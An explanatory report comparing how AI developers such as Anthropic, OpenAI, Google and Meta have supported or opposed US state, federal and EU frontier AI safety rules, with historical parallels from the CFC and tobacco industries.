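# Splits among AI companies over safety regulation and what predicts them

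## What are binding AI safety rules, and whom do they affect?

A binding AI safety rule is a legal duty meant to prevent severe harm from AI models and enforced through penalties, courts or a regulator. Most such rules apply to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

American laws define "severe" fairly exactly. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), covers single incidents in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The European Union's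 AI Act also covers violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that compared nine sets of rules and commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress has not, though members had made three major proposals by early December 2026.

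### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord with President Trump that centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework. The White House has since said that the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Illinois requires annual outside audits by statute. The audits may turn out to be much the same, but the accord and the statute differ in what happens to a company that skips them and in whether they cover companies that never signed the accord.

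In a 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies write that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Senator Adam Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can make independent monitoring a requirement for every company.

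Some arrangements combine voluntary and binding elements. Major developers already wrote and published safety plans by choice, according to SB 53, which makes the practice compulsory and penalises a large developer that breaks its own plan. The company still chooses most of the plan's content. Enforcement is limited because only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a company counts as large. In the EU, companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, which explains how to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes.

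### The kinds of duty, from light to heavy

The lightest kind of binding rule requires a company to publish a safety plan. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it tests for catastrophic risk, acts on the results, secures its model weights (the trained parameters that make up the model) and responds to incidents. It must review the plan every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law sets no level of danger above which a model may not go on sale. AEI defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The drawback is that a vague plan is hard to violate.

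The rules also set deadlines for incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York generally allows 72 hours, and the EU's code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm, according to CSIS. Routine reporting costs little, but companies might fear the publicity. California's SB 53 reduces that concern by exempting the reports from the state's public records law.

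An outside compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own plan require. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares the auditors to accounting firms, which verify companies' financial records and stake their reputation on the result. But AI auditors still lack the settled standards that financial auditors work from. California has only now passed bills to develop standards for AI auditors and to keep unregistered ones out of the market.

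Third-party evaluation covers any test or audit of a model or of a company's safety practices by an outside body. The more demanding form tests whether the model is dangerous, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A developer that kept every promise in a weak safety plan could pass a compliance audit and still do badly on these tests. According to CSIS, drafts of both the New York and California laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both final texts. The EU's code requires it, but exempts a developer whose model resembles one already considered safe, or who cannot find qualified evaluators.

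When a rule requires approval before release, a company may not sell a model until it gets permission. Delay then costs the company money, and a refusal can wipe out the return on a training run. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two federal proposals near this end of the scale. Schiff's MONITOR Act would license advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government-set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

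Unlike all of these, liability for harm may require no paperwork, and a developer pays only after something has gone wrong, with no obvious upper limit. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A House draft from October 2026, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Ranking liability as the heaviest duty is a judgement call, because a developer that thinks a serious accident is very unlikely might prefer liability to a licence.

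Bills usually combine several provisions, which makes it hard to describe a company as simply for or against one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a legal duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block models and an override of state AI laws. A company could accept the duty of care and the blocking power in order to get the override.

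### Thresholds and preemption

Lawmakers mostly use size to decide whom to cover. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or developer. SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties, such as reporting incidents. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". The full safety plan and civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

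The EU sets lower thresholds, with basic duties starting at 10²³ operations and heavier ones at 10²⁵. These cover many more models. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which listed three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count relies on estimates because developers seldom publish their training compute, so the real number above 10²⁶ may be larger.

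The usual objection to compute thresholds is that smaller models may be just as dangerous as larger ones. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security." The EU addresses this by letting its AI Office designate smaller models individually. A Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead, and covers models that cost more than $5 million to train if the developer spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover cheap but capable systems like the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

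Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A House draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call their bill a floor in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

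The same federal duty can tighten or loosen the law, depending on what it replaces. If a company subject to Illinois's annual audit asks Congress for a national transparency rule that bars stricter state laws, it is in effect asking for fewer duties than it has now. There is still a serious case for national rules. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, and that bills such as those in California and New York risk imposing costs far outside those states that outweigh the local benefits.

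### Two kinds of compliance cost

Fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. A $2 million annual audit, for example, would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $20 billion.

A per-unit compliance cost grows with the amount a company sells. Suppose a law requires an identity check on every customer, at $1 each. A company with a million customers pays $1 million and one with fifty million pays $50 million, so neither gains much of an advantage over the other. Liability is more like a per-unit cost, since a more widely used model has more chances to do harm.

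People often complain that regulation hurts small companies most because compliance has fixed costs. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports a Trump executive order's version of this complaint, that fifty different state regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The complaint is weak against a law like SB 53, whose revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups from the expensive parts, but stronger against laws with low thresholds or none.

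Raising rivals' costs means benefiting from a rule because it burdens one's competitors more. A large developer might welcome the $2 million audit for this reason if smaller competitors also had to pay for one.

### The groups with a stake

- Frontier developers carry most of the duties directly. SB 53 and the New York law bind nobody else.
- Chip makers such as Nvidia, and cloud owners such as Amazon and Microsoft, sell the computing power that training consumes. Few rules name them, although SB 1047 would have given duties to the operators of computing clusters. Any rule that slows training could cut their sales.
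- Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter them. They cannot recall the copies, which makes a duty to shut a model down, or liability for what strangers do with it, especially awkward for them.
- Start-ups may train small models of their own or build on other companies' models. They worry about fixed costs and about losing access to cheap or open models.
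- Investors own shares in some or all of these companies, and a rule that helps one holding can hurt another.
- Deployers are businesses that use another company's AI model in their own products or operations, for example a bank with an AI help desk. They may pay for safety rules through higher prices, or gain from them if the models become more reliable.
- Trade associations lobby on behalf of member companies, which do not always agree with one another.

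One company can belong to several groups. Google trains frontier models, designs chips, rents out computing power, publishes open-weight models, owns part of Anthropic and uses AI throughout its own products. A rule that helps one of those businesses may hurt another, and outsiders rarely see how the company weighs these competing interests.

### How outsiders learn a company's position

An endorsement is the plainest evidence of a company's position. But the company chooses when to give it, and risks little by backing a bill that is already sure to pass. The endorsement may also be strategic support, meaning public backing for a rule by a company that would rather have no rule. Letters to lawmakers tend to be more precise about what the writer wants changed. Joint letters are less precise, since every signer has to accept the text and the sharper demands may be dropped.

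Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025, with new highs for OpenAI and Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. But lobbyists must list only the bills they worked on in federal disclosures, not whether their client supported or opposed them.

Public comments on proposed rules do give reasons. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before finalizing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the evidence each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, so a company's comment is a better guide to what it wants than to why. Comments also exist only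 where an agency has asked for them, and most fights over frontier AI have taken place in legislatures.

Campaign money often goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. A large donation shows that the donor cares about the outcome, but it is seldom tied to a specific bill, and an executive's personal donation does not establish the company's position. A company can also stay silent about a bill, or even praise it, while a trade association it helps fund opposes it. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it is neutral, and an association's opposition does not prove that any one member opposes the bill.

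Leaked drafts come closest to showing what a company asks for in private, and one from October 2026 shows why "supports regulation" means little unless the duty is specified. In September, Schiff had written that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". A month later, *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the bill's terms. Outside evaluators would have to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but could certify themselves as qualified. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgement. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

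Hashim criticizes the draft but says it has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. The leaked text is also only one version, and it may be an opening bid. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Even so, a company could call itself a supporter of federal safety regulation by backing either this draft, which would require the government to go to court to block a model, or the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary block one directly.

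## Which AI companies have backed safety rules so far, and which have opposed them?

Anthropic has endorsed more binding safety rules than any other large AI developer: California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and a Massachusetts proposal stricter than both. OpenAI opposed California's bills in 2024 and 2025, endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026, and opposed the Massachusetts proposal a few months later. Google opposed the two strictest state measures. Meta has opposed some rules and accepted others. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have seldom taken a position on a state bill under their own names.

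### California's SB 1047 (2024)

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The attorney general could have sued over harm already done or an imminent threat to public safety.

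OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google registered its position with the legislature as "Oppose Unless Amended". Meta registered "Concerns", a milder label that understated its opposition. Trade associations and venture investors also lobbied against the bill.

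Anthropic's first position on the bill was "Support If Amended". It asked legislators to remove enforcement that could begin before any harm had occurred, and to rely instead on penalties for companies whose carelessness led to a disaster. Legislators made some of the changes. In August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the text worrying. People often count that letter as an endorsement, though Anthropic said only that the bill was probably better than no bill.

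Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was the only head of a frontier developer to back SB 1047 outright, in a post on X that described the decision as a tough call. Since he controls the company, it is reasonable to read the post as xAI's view, though a personal post commits a company to less than a letter to the legislature.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, and in his veto message he criticized its strict requirements for even the simplest things those models do, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

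### Transparency laws in California and New York (2025)

Wiener followed the next year with SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped almost everything the companies had fought over, including the outside audit, the shutdown requirement and the bar on releasing a dangerous model. Besides the published safety plan and the incident reports, a developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

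Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI opposed it, in a letter asking Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is in some ways stricter than SB 53, so OpenAI's objection can't have been simply that California was asking too much. It seems to have cared more about answering to one authority than to several. (A company that had already decided to sign the EU code would also have found this a cheap thing to offer.)

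Meta waited until the legislature had passed SB 53 before saying that the bill had areas for improvement but was a step in the right direction. Praising the bill at that point had no downside for Meta. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI took no clear public position of their own.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes his remark that the law "does a little, not enough". ARI itself objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. That weakness probably made the law easier for companies to accept.

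New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out tougher. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Three trade associations opposed it: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta; the AI Alliance, which includes Meta; and Tech:NYC, which includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. None of those companies opposed the bill as publicly as their associations did.

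Anthropic was also unhappy with the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads the company's policy work, criticized the bill's broad definitions and warned that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic made these criticisms the same summer it endorsed SB 53, so it had no policy of supporting every state safety bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The signed version covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and drops the restriction on releasing models. An earlier draft also required outside audits, and NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* attributes their removal to heavy industry influence. Once the text was settled, Anthropic and OpenAI both praised it and asked Congress for a national law.

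### The EU's code of practice (2025)

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the higher of the AI Act's two thresholds.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European developers that had earlier persuaded the French and German governments to resist the AI Act's rules for such models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

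Signing the code is weak evidence of support, since the AI Act binds a company either way and signing gives it a clearer way to show that it complies. While the Act was being negotiated, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, several of which later signed, all lobbied to weaken the relevant part, mostly out of public view. Anthropic does not appear to have joined them. Signing shows at most that a company preferred the code to finding its own way to meet the Act's requirements.

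Meta's refusal is more informative, because the company gave up that clearer route and drew criticism for doing so. xAI's partial signature is informative for the same reason. It accepted the safety duties but not the rest, which fits with Musk's support for SB 1047.

### Illinois's SB 315 (2026)

Illinois went further than California and New York in May 2026. Its SB 315 requires developers to publish safety plans and pay for an independent compliance audit every year.

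Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to NYU Stern. Three technology trade associations, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed auditing methods or settled safety standards. NYU Stern calls this argument weak. It is a better argument against strict penalties in the first year than against audits themselves, since few people will train as auditors until companies are required to hire them.

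OpenAI's endorsement was a change from the year before, when it opposed a law that didn't require audits. Developments Today's *Illinois moves toward mandatory outside audits for frontier AI labs*, which summarizes a WIRED report, says that OpenAI's chief of global affairs described the company's policy strategy as now built around passing a series of state laws. That would make sense if OpenAI no longer expected Congress to act soon. If states were going to pass laws anyway, OpenAI could help choose which one other states copied.

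### The Massachusetts proposal (2026)

The Massachusetts proposal began as a near copy of SB 53 and became much stricter within a week. It is part of an economic development bill. Neither Governor Maura Healey's original version of the bill nor the version the House passed 148 to 2 on 8 July had AI safety rules (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

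The Massachusetts Senate's budget committee added AI safety rules to a bill on 16 July. The bill, *Senate No. 3178* (2026), uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and California's deadlines for reporting incidents. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also set aside $75 million in grants for developing and using AI in Massachusetts industries.

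A week later Senator Rush offered an amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), to add duties for large frontier developers. They would have to publish a report on their models' risks at least every 180 days, pay for an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, and hire an outside evaluator to assess the models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Senators passed the package just after midnight on 24 July with AI rules attached, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

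#### How the outside evaluations would work

The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models, including ones the developer uses only internally, and to unredacted versions of its safety documents. It could also question the developer, which would have to give reasonable answers. For each type of catastrophic risk, the evaluator would weigh what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. It would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes the other risks harder to monitor.

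The evaluator would then review the company's risk report and state whether it disagreed with any of the claims, including the overall level of risk. This is the biggest departure from the Illinois audit, which assesses whether a developer kept its promises. A Massachusetts evaluator could conclude that the developer kept its promises but that its model is dangerous anyway, and would have to publish that conclusion within 30 days of delivering it to the company.

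Together, the two timetables make the duty slightly heavier than it looks. Each risk report triggers an evaluation within 30 days. A company that published a report every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, because those triggered by its reports would be too far apart to meet the 120-day limit. If it published reports every 120 days, it could manage with three.

Companies would keep some protections. They could require evaluators to work on site and forbid them to copy documents, and the published reports could leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security. A developer could also divide the work among several evaluators. It would pay them market rates unless the state found other funding, and it could not tie the fee to the result. Like other auditors, evaluators might still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. The amendment tries to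 limit this by requiring them to disclose their other work for the company and by letting the attorney general publish ratings of them.

Massachusetts could not use the evaluation findings to halt AI development, as Ryan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. A company with a bad evaluation would face pressure mainly from customers, investors, journalists and other governments that read it.

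#### What the companies say about it

Anthropic calls the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, wrote on X that the bill set a higher standard for safety while leaving room for innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project also support the bill's AI provisions.

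Anthropic declared its support before the outcome was decided, when two of its largest competitors were opposed. Its support is therefore better evidence than Meta's remarks about SB 53, though it doesn't show why Anthropic holds the view.

OpenAI wants Massachusetts to adopt the Illinois model. On 18 and 19 August, its policy executives wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

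Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that inconsistent state rules create confusion without making anyone safer. But the Massachusetts text shares its thresholds and deadlines with California's law, and its annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. A company that complied with both of those laws would already have done most of the work needed to comply with the Massachusetts text. The risk report and the evaluation would remain, but no other state has a conflicting version of either. The inconsistency is that Massachusetts would require more. OpenAI would have a better case if five or six states each required evaluations on a different schedule.

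OpenAI also argues that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models, which might protect people against the attacks lawmakers fear. Fowler compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is fair about the depth of the work but less convincing about delay, because nothing in the amendment makes a release wait for an evaluation. Evaluations are scheduled by date, so a company could release a model the day after one ended.

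Evaluations could still delay some releases indirectly. The evaluators would need time from the same safety staff who prepare a release, and a company might hold a model back to avoid launching it just before a critical report. Legislators could prevent much of this delay by letting a developer postpone an evaluation for a few weeks around the release of a defensive tool. If OpenAI opposed the bill even with such a clause, that would suggest delay was not its main concern.

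Google objects that there are no standards yet for these tests, so neither the results nor a company's compliance would be certain, according to Shopifreaks, which cites reporting by The Information. The amendment partly supports this objection. Evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The attorney general would have a year from the date the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators. The first evaluations could therefore come due before those standards existed, and two competent firms could test the same model and disagree. A later start date would fix most of these problems.

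Google signed the EU code, which also calls for outside evaluation. But the Massachusetts proposal lacks the code's exceptions, such as the one for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so Google's positions on the two are consistent.

Only OpenAI and Google have clearly stated objections to the state AI safety bill, though The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other big technology firms in general. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI may well share those objections, but they haven't said so publicly.

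#### Where the bill stands in December 2026

In early December the bill was still with a conference committee of three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives, who had been trying since 30 July to merge the two chambers' versions. Since the House version has no AI provisions, the House members can accept the Senate's rules, ask for weaker ones, or trade them away for something else in a large spending package.

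Unfinished bills expire when the session ends on 5 January 2027. In November, the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then outstanding (Lisinski 2026, *Lower your expectations*). On 3 December, lawmakers still could not promise that every proposal would reach the governor (Lisinski 2026, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*). Mendelsohn writes that the House's chief budget negotiator doubted that lawmakers would finish everything, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic.

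An economic development bill has a better chance of passing than most bills, because many members have local projects in it. The bill could still pass without the AI provisions. Healey would have to sign the final bill, and she has been trying to attract AI companies to the state. If the provisions fail, it will be hard to tell whether OpenAI and Google defeated them or the House ran out of time.

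### The positions side by side

In the table, "endorsed" means a company supported a measure before the outcome was settled. "Accepted" means it signed the EU code, or spoke well of a law once the text was final. "Sought changes" means it asked for amendments without opposing the measure outright. "Unknown" includes cases where only a trade association spoke.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU code (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Massachusetts (2026) |
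|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes | Endorsed | Sought changes, then accepted | Accepted | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Accepted | Accepted | Endorsed | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted | Unknown | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | Accepted | Unknown | Opposed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted | Unknown | Unknown |
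| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Endorsed (Musk) | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted safety chapter only | Unknown | Unknown |

Nearly half of the cells in the table are unknown. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a known position on all six measures, so any explanation of the splits based on this record mostly explains how those two companies differ.

Many of the positions marked unknown in the table are probably opposition. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, which fought both the RAISE Act and SB 315, and a large member that strongly disagreed could usually persuade its association to stay quiet. But some members may have gone along with a position they didn't much care about, so coding every member as an opponent would make the industry look more hostile than the evidence supports.

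Anthropic is the most consistent supporter. It has not opposed any of the six measures, although it wanted changes to both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. It has also become more willing to accept strict rules. In 2024 it hesitated over SB 1047, which required yearly audits, and in 2026 it endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring evaluations every four months. This may be because SB 1047 would have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred, a power Anthropic had asked legislators to remove, while the Massachusetts bill would mainly require disclosure. Anthropic's federal record is less clear, because the draft bill it circulated this autumn would have overridden the Illinois law it had just endorsed.

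OpenAI's position has changed the most, from opposing a light transparency law in 2025 to endorsing yearly audits in 2026, though events in Massachusetts showed the limits of that change. Google has been consistent when it has taken a public position, opposing the strict state measures and signing the EU code. Meta's record is harder to summarize because it praised SB 53 and refused to sign the EU code within about two months. Meta may accept requirements to publish information but resist rules that reach further into how it builds and releases models, though these two decisions could also have many other explanations.

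There is only partial evidence that the companies divide more sharply over rules that impose heavier duties. Anthropic and OpenAI were on opposite sides of SB 53, the lightest of the state laws, but on the same side of the heavier SB 315. On SB 1047, probably the heaviest measure, xAI was the only competitor that fully disagreed with the three largest opponents, and Anthropic's position was somewhere in between. The split may be widest over moderately strict rules, which some developers find acceptable and others don't, and narrower over rules that nearly all of them consider too strict.

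The measures that became law are also a biased sample. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while those close to existing industry practice had passed. A company can have a good record of supporting enacted laws if legislators first removed the provisions it would have opposed. The RAISE Act is the clearest case, since both Anthropic and OpenAI liked it better after the audits and the ban on release were removed.

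Proposals in Illinois and Massachusetts offer the clearest comparison of how companies respond to lighter and heavier duties. They came within months of each other, and both include a yearly compliance audit. The main difference is that Massachusetts would add independent tests of whether the models are dangerous. Anthropic endorsed both proposals, while OpenAI endorsed the Illinois proposal and opposed the Massachusetts one.

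But the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI objects to the tests or to a second state setting different rules from the first, because the uniform standard it asks for is also less strict. After its August letters, OpenAI said it wanted independent assessments handled at the federal level, according to Shopifreaks. Its response to a federal bill requiring outside evaluators to test models every 120 days would show how much of its objection was about rules differing between states.

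## What divided other industries when regulation came?

Coalition splintering, in which some members of an industry break with the rest to support a rule, is much older than AI. Chemical, tobacco, aluminium and car companies have all split this way. The supporters often expected the rule to cost them less than it would cost their competitors. They also tended to believe some rule was coming anyway. It is hard to tell how much each belief mattered.

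### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals for refrigeration, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and cleaning electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but spent most of the next 12 years arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify controls.

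In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production. European producers were slower to support regulation. They accepted only limits loose enough to allow some growth, and France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

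*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont changed its position on CFC limits largely because it stood to profit. In the 1970s, American consumers and regulators turned against CFC aerosols, and US producers lost about a fifth of the world market and were left with idle factories. CFC prices barely rose in real terms for more than a decade. European producers kept their aerosol sales, so they had more to lose from a limit.

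The substitutes looked like a better business than CFCs. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. Refrigerator makers would hardly notice the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But customers had no reason to buy an expensive substitute while they could still get CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

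Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejects much of this account in a reply in Grist (2011). He says that DuPont had no proven substitutes when it changed sides, and that American producers had endorsed only something like a freeze on emissions and protested loudly when negotiators moved towards a 50% cut. In his account, the main technical advances came after the treaty, from early 1988 onwards, because companies now had a reason to pay for the research.

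Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article. In their more cautious 1997 paper, Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's progress on substitutes limited and mention a breakthrough only as something European producers feared.

There is some evidence that DuPont had a head start. In 1980 it patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. Falkner adds that the company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. But a patented process can be many years from commercial production, and as late as 1988 the industry didn't expect to reach that stage with HFC-134a before 1993.

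Profit alone does not easily explain when DuPont came to support CFC regulation. Its CFC business was already weak in 1980, and it knew which chemicals might replace CFCs. If the prospect of higher prices had been enough to make it support a ban, it could have asked for one then. Instead, it cut its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and revived that research in 1986 when the threat returned.

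By 1986, British scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions. The company's environmental manager also believed strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A treaty was likely to set a slower timetable, and it would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

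The science and the threat of domestic rules therefore explain the timing of DuPont's move better than profit does. Profit helps explain why DuPont moved before Atochem, which could read the same scientific papers.

DuPont's second change of position, in March 1988, is harder to interpret. Days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its executives later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect made the decision in 1986. Falkner points out that the panel's report did not call for any particular policy, and that most industries using CFCs kept defending the treaty's weaker limits.

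The treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). DuPont had supported the treaty expecting to profit, but it gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and scheduled an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. World consumption of the CFC they had used fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

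### The 2009 tobacco law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. Manufacturers had to register with the agency, accept inspections every two years, print larger health warnings and get approval for most new products. The FDA could restrict advertising and order changes to what went into a cigarette, but could not ban cigarettes or require manufacturers to remove all of the nicotine.

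Philip Morris, which had about half of the US cigarette market, supported the bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, with about 38% between them, opposed it. All three said they accepted FDA regulation in principle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), so they differed over how much power the agency should have and who would gain from it.

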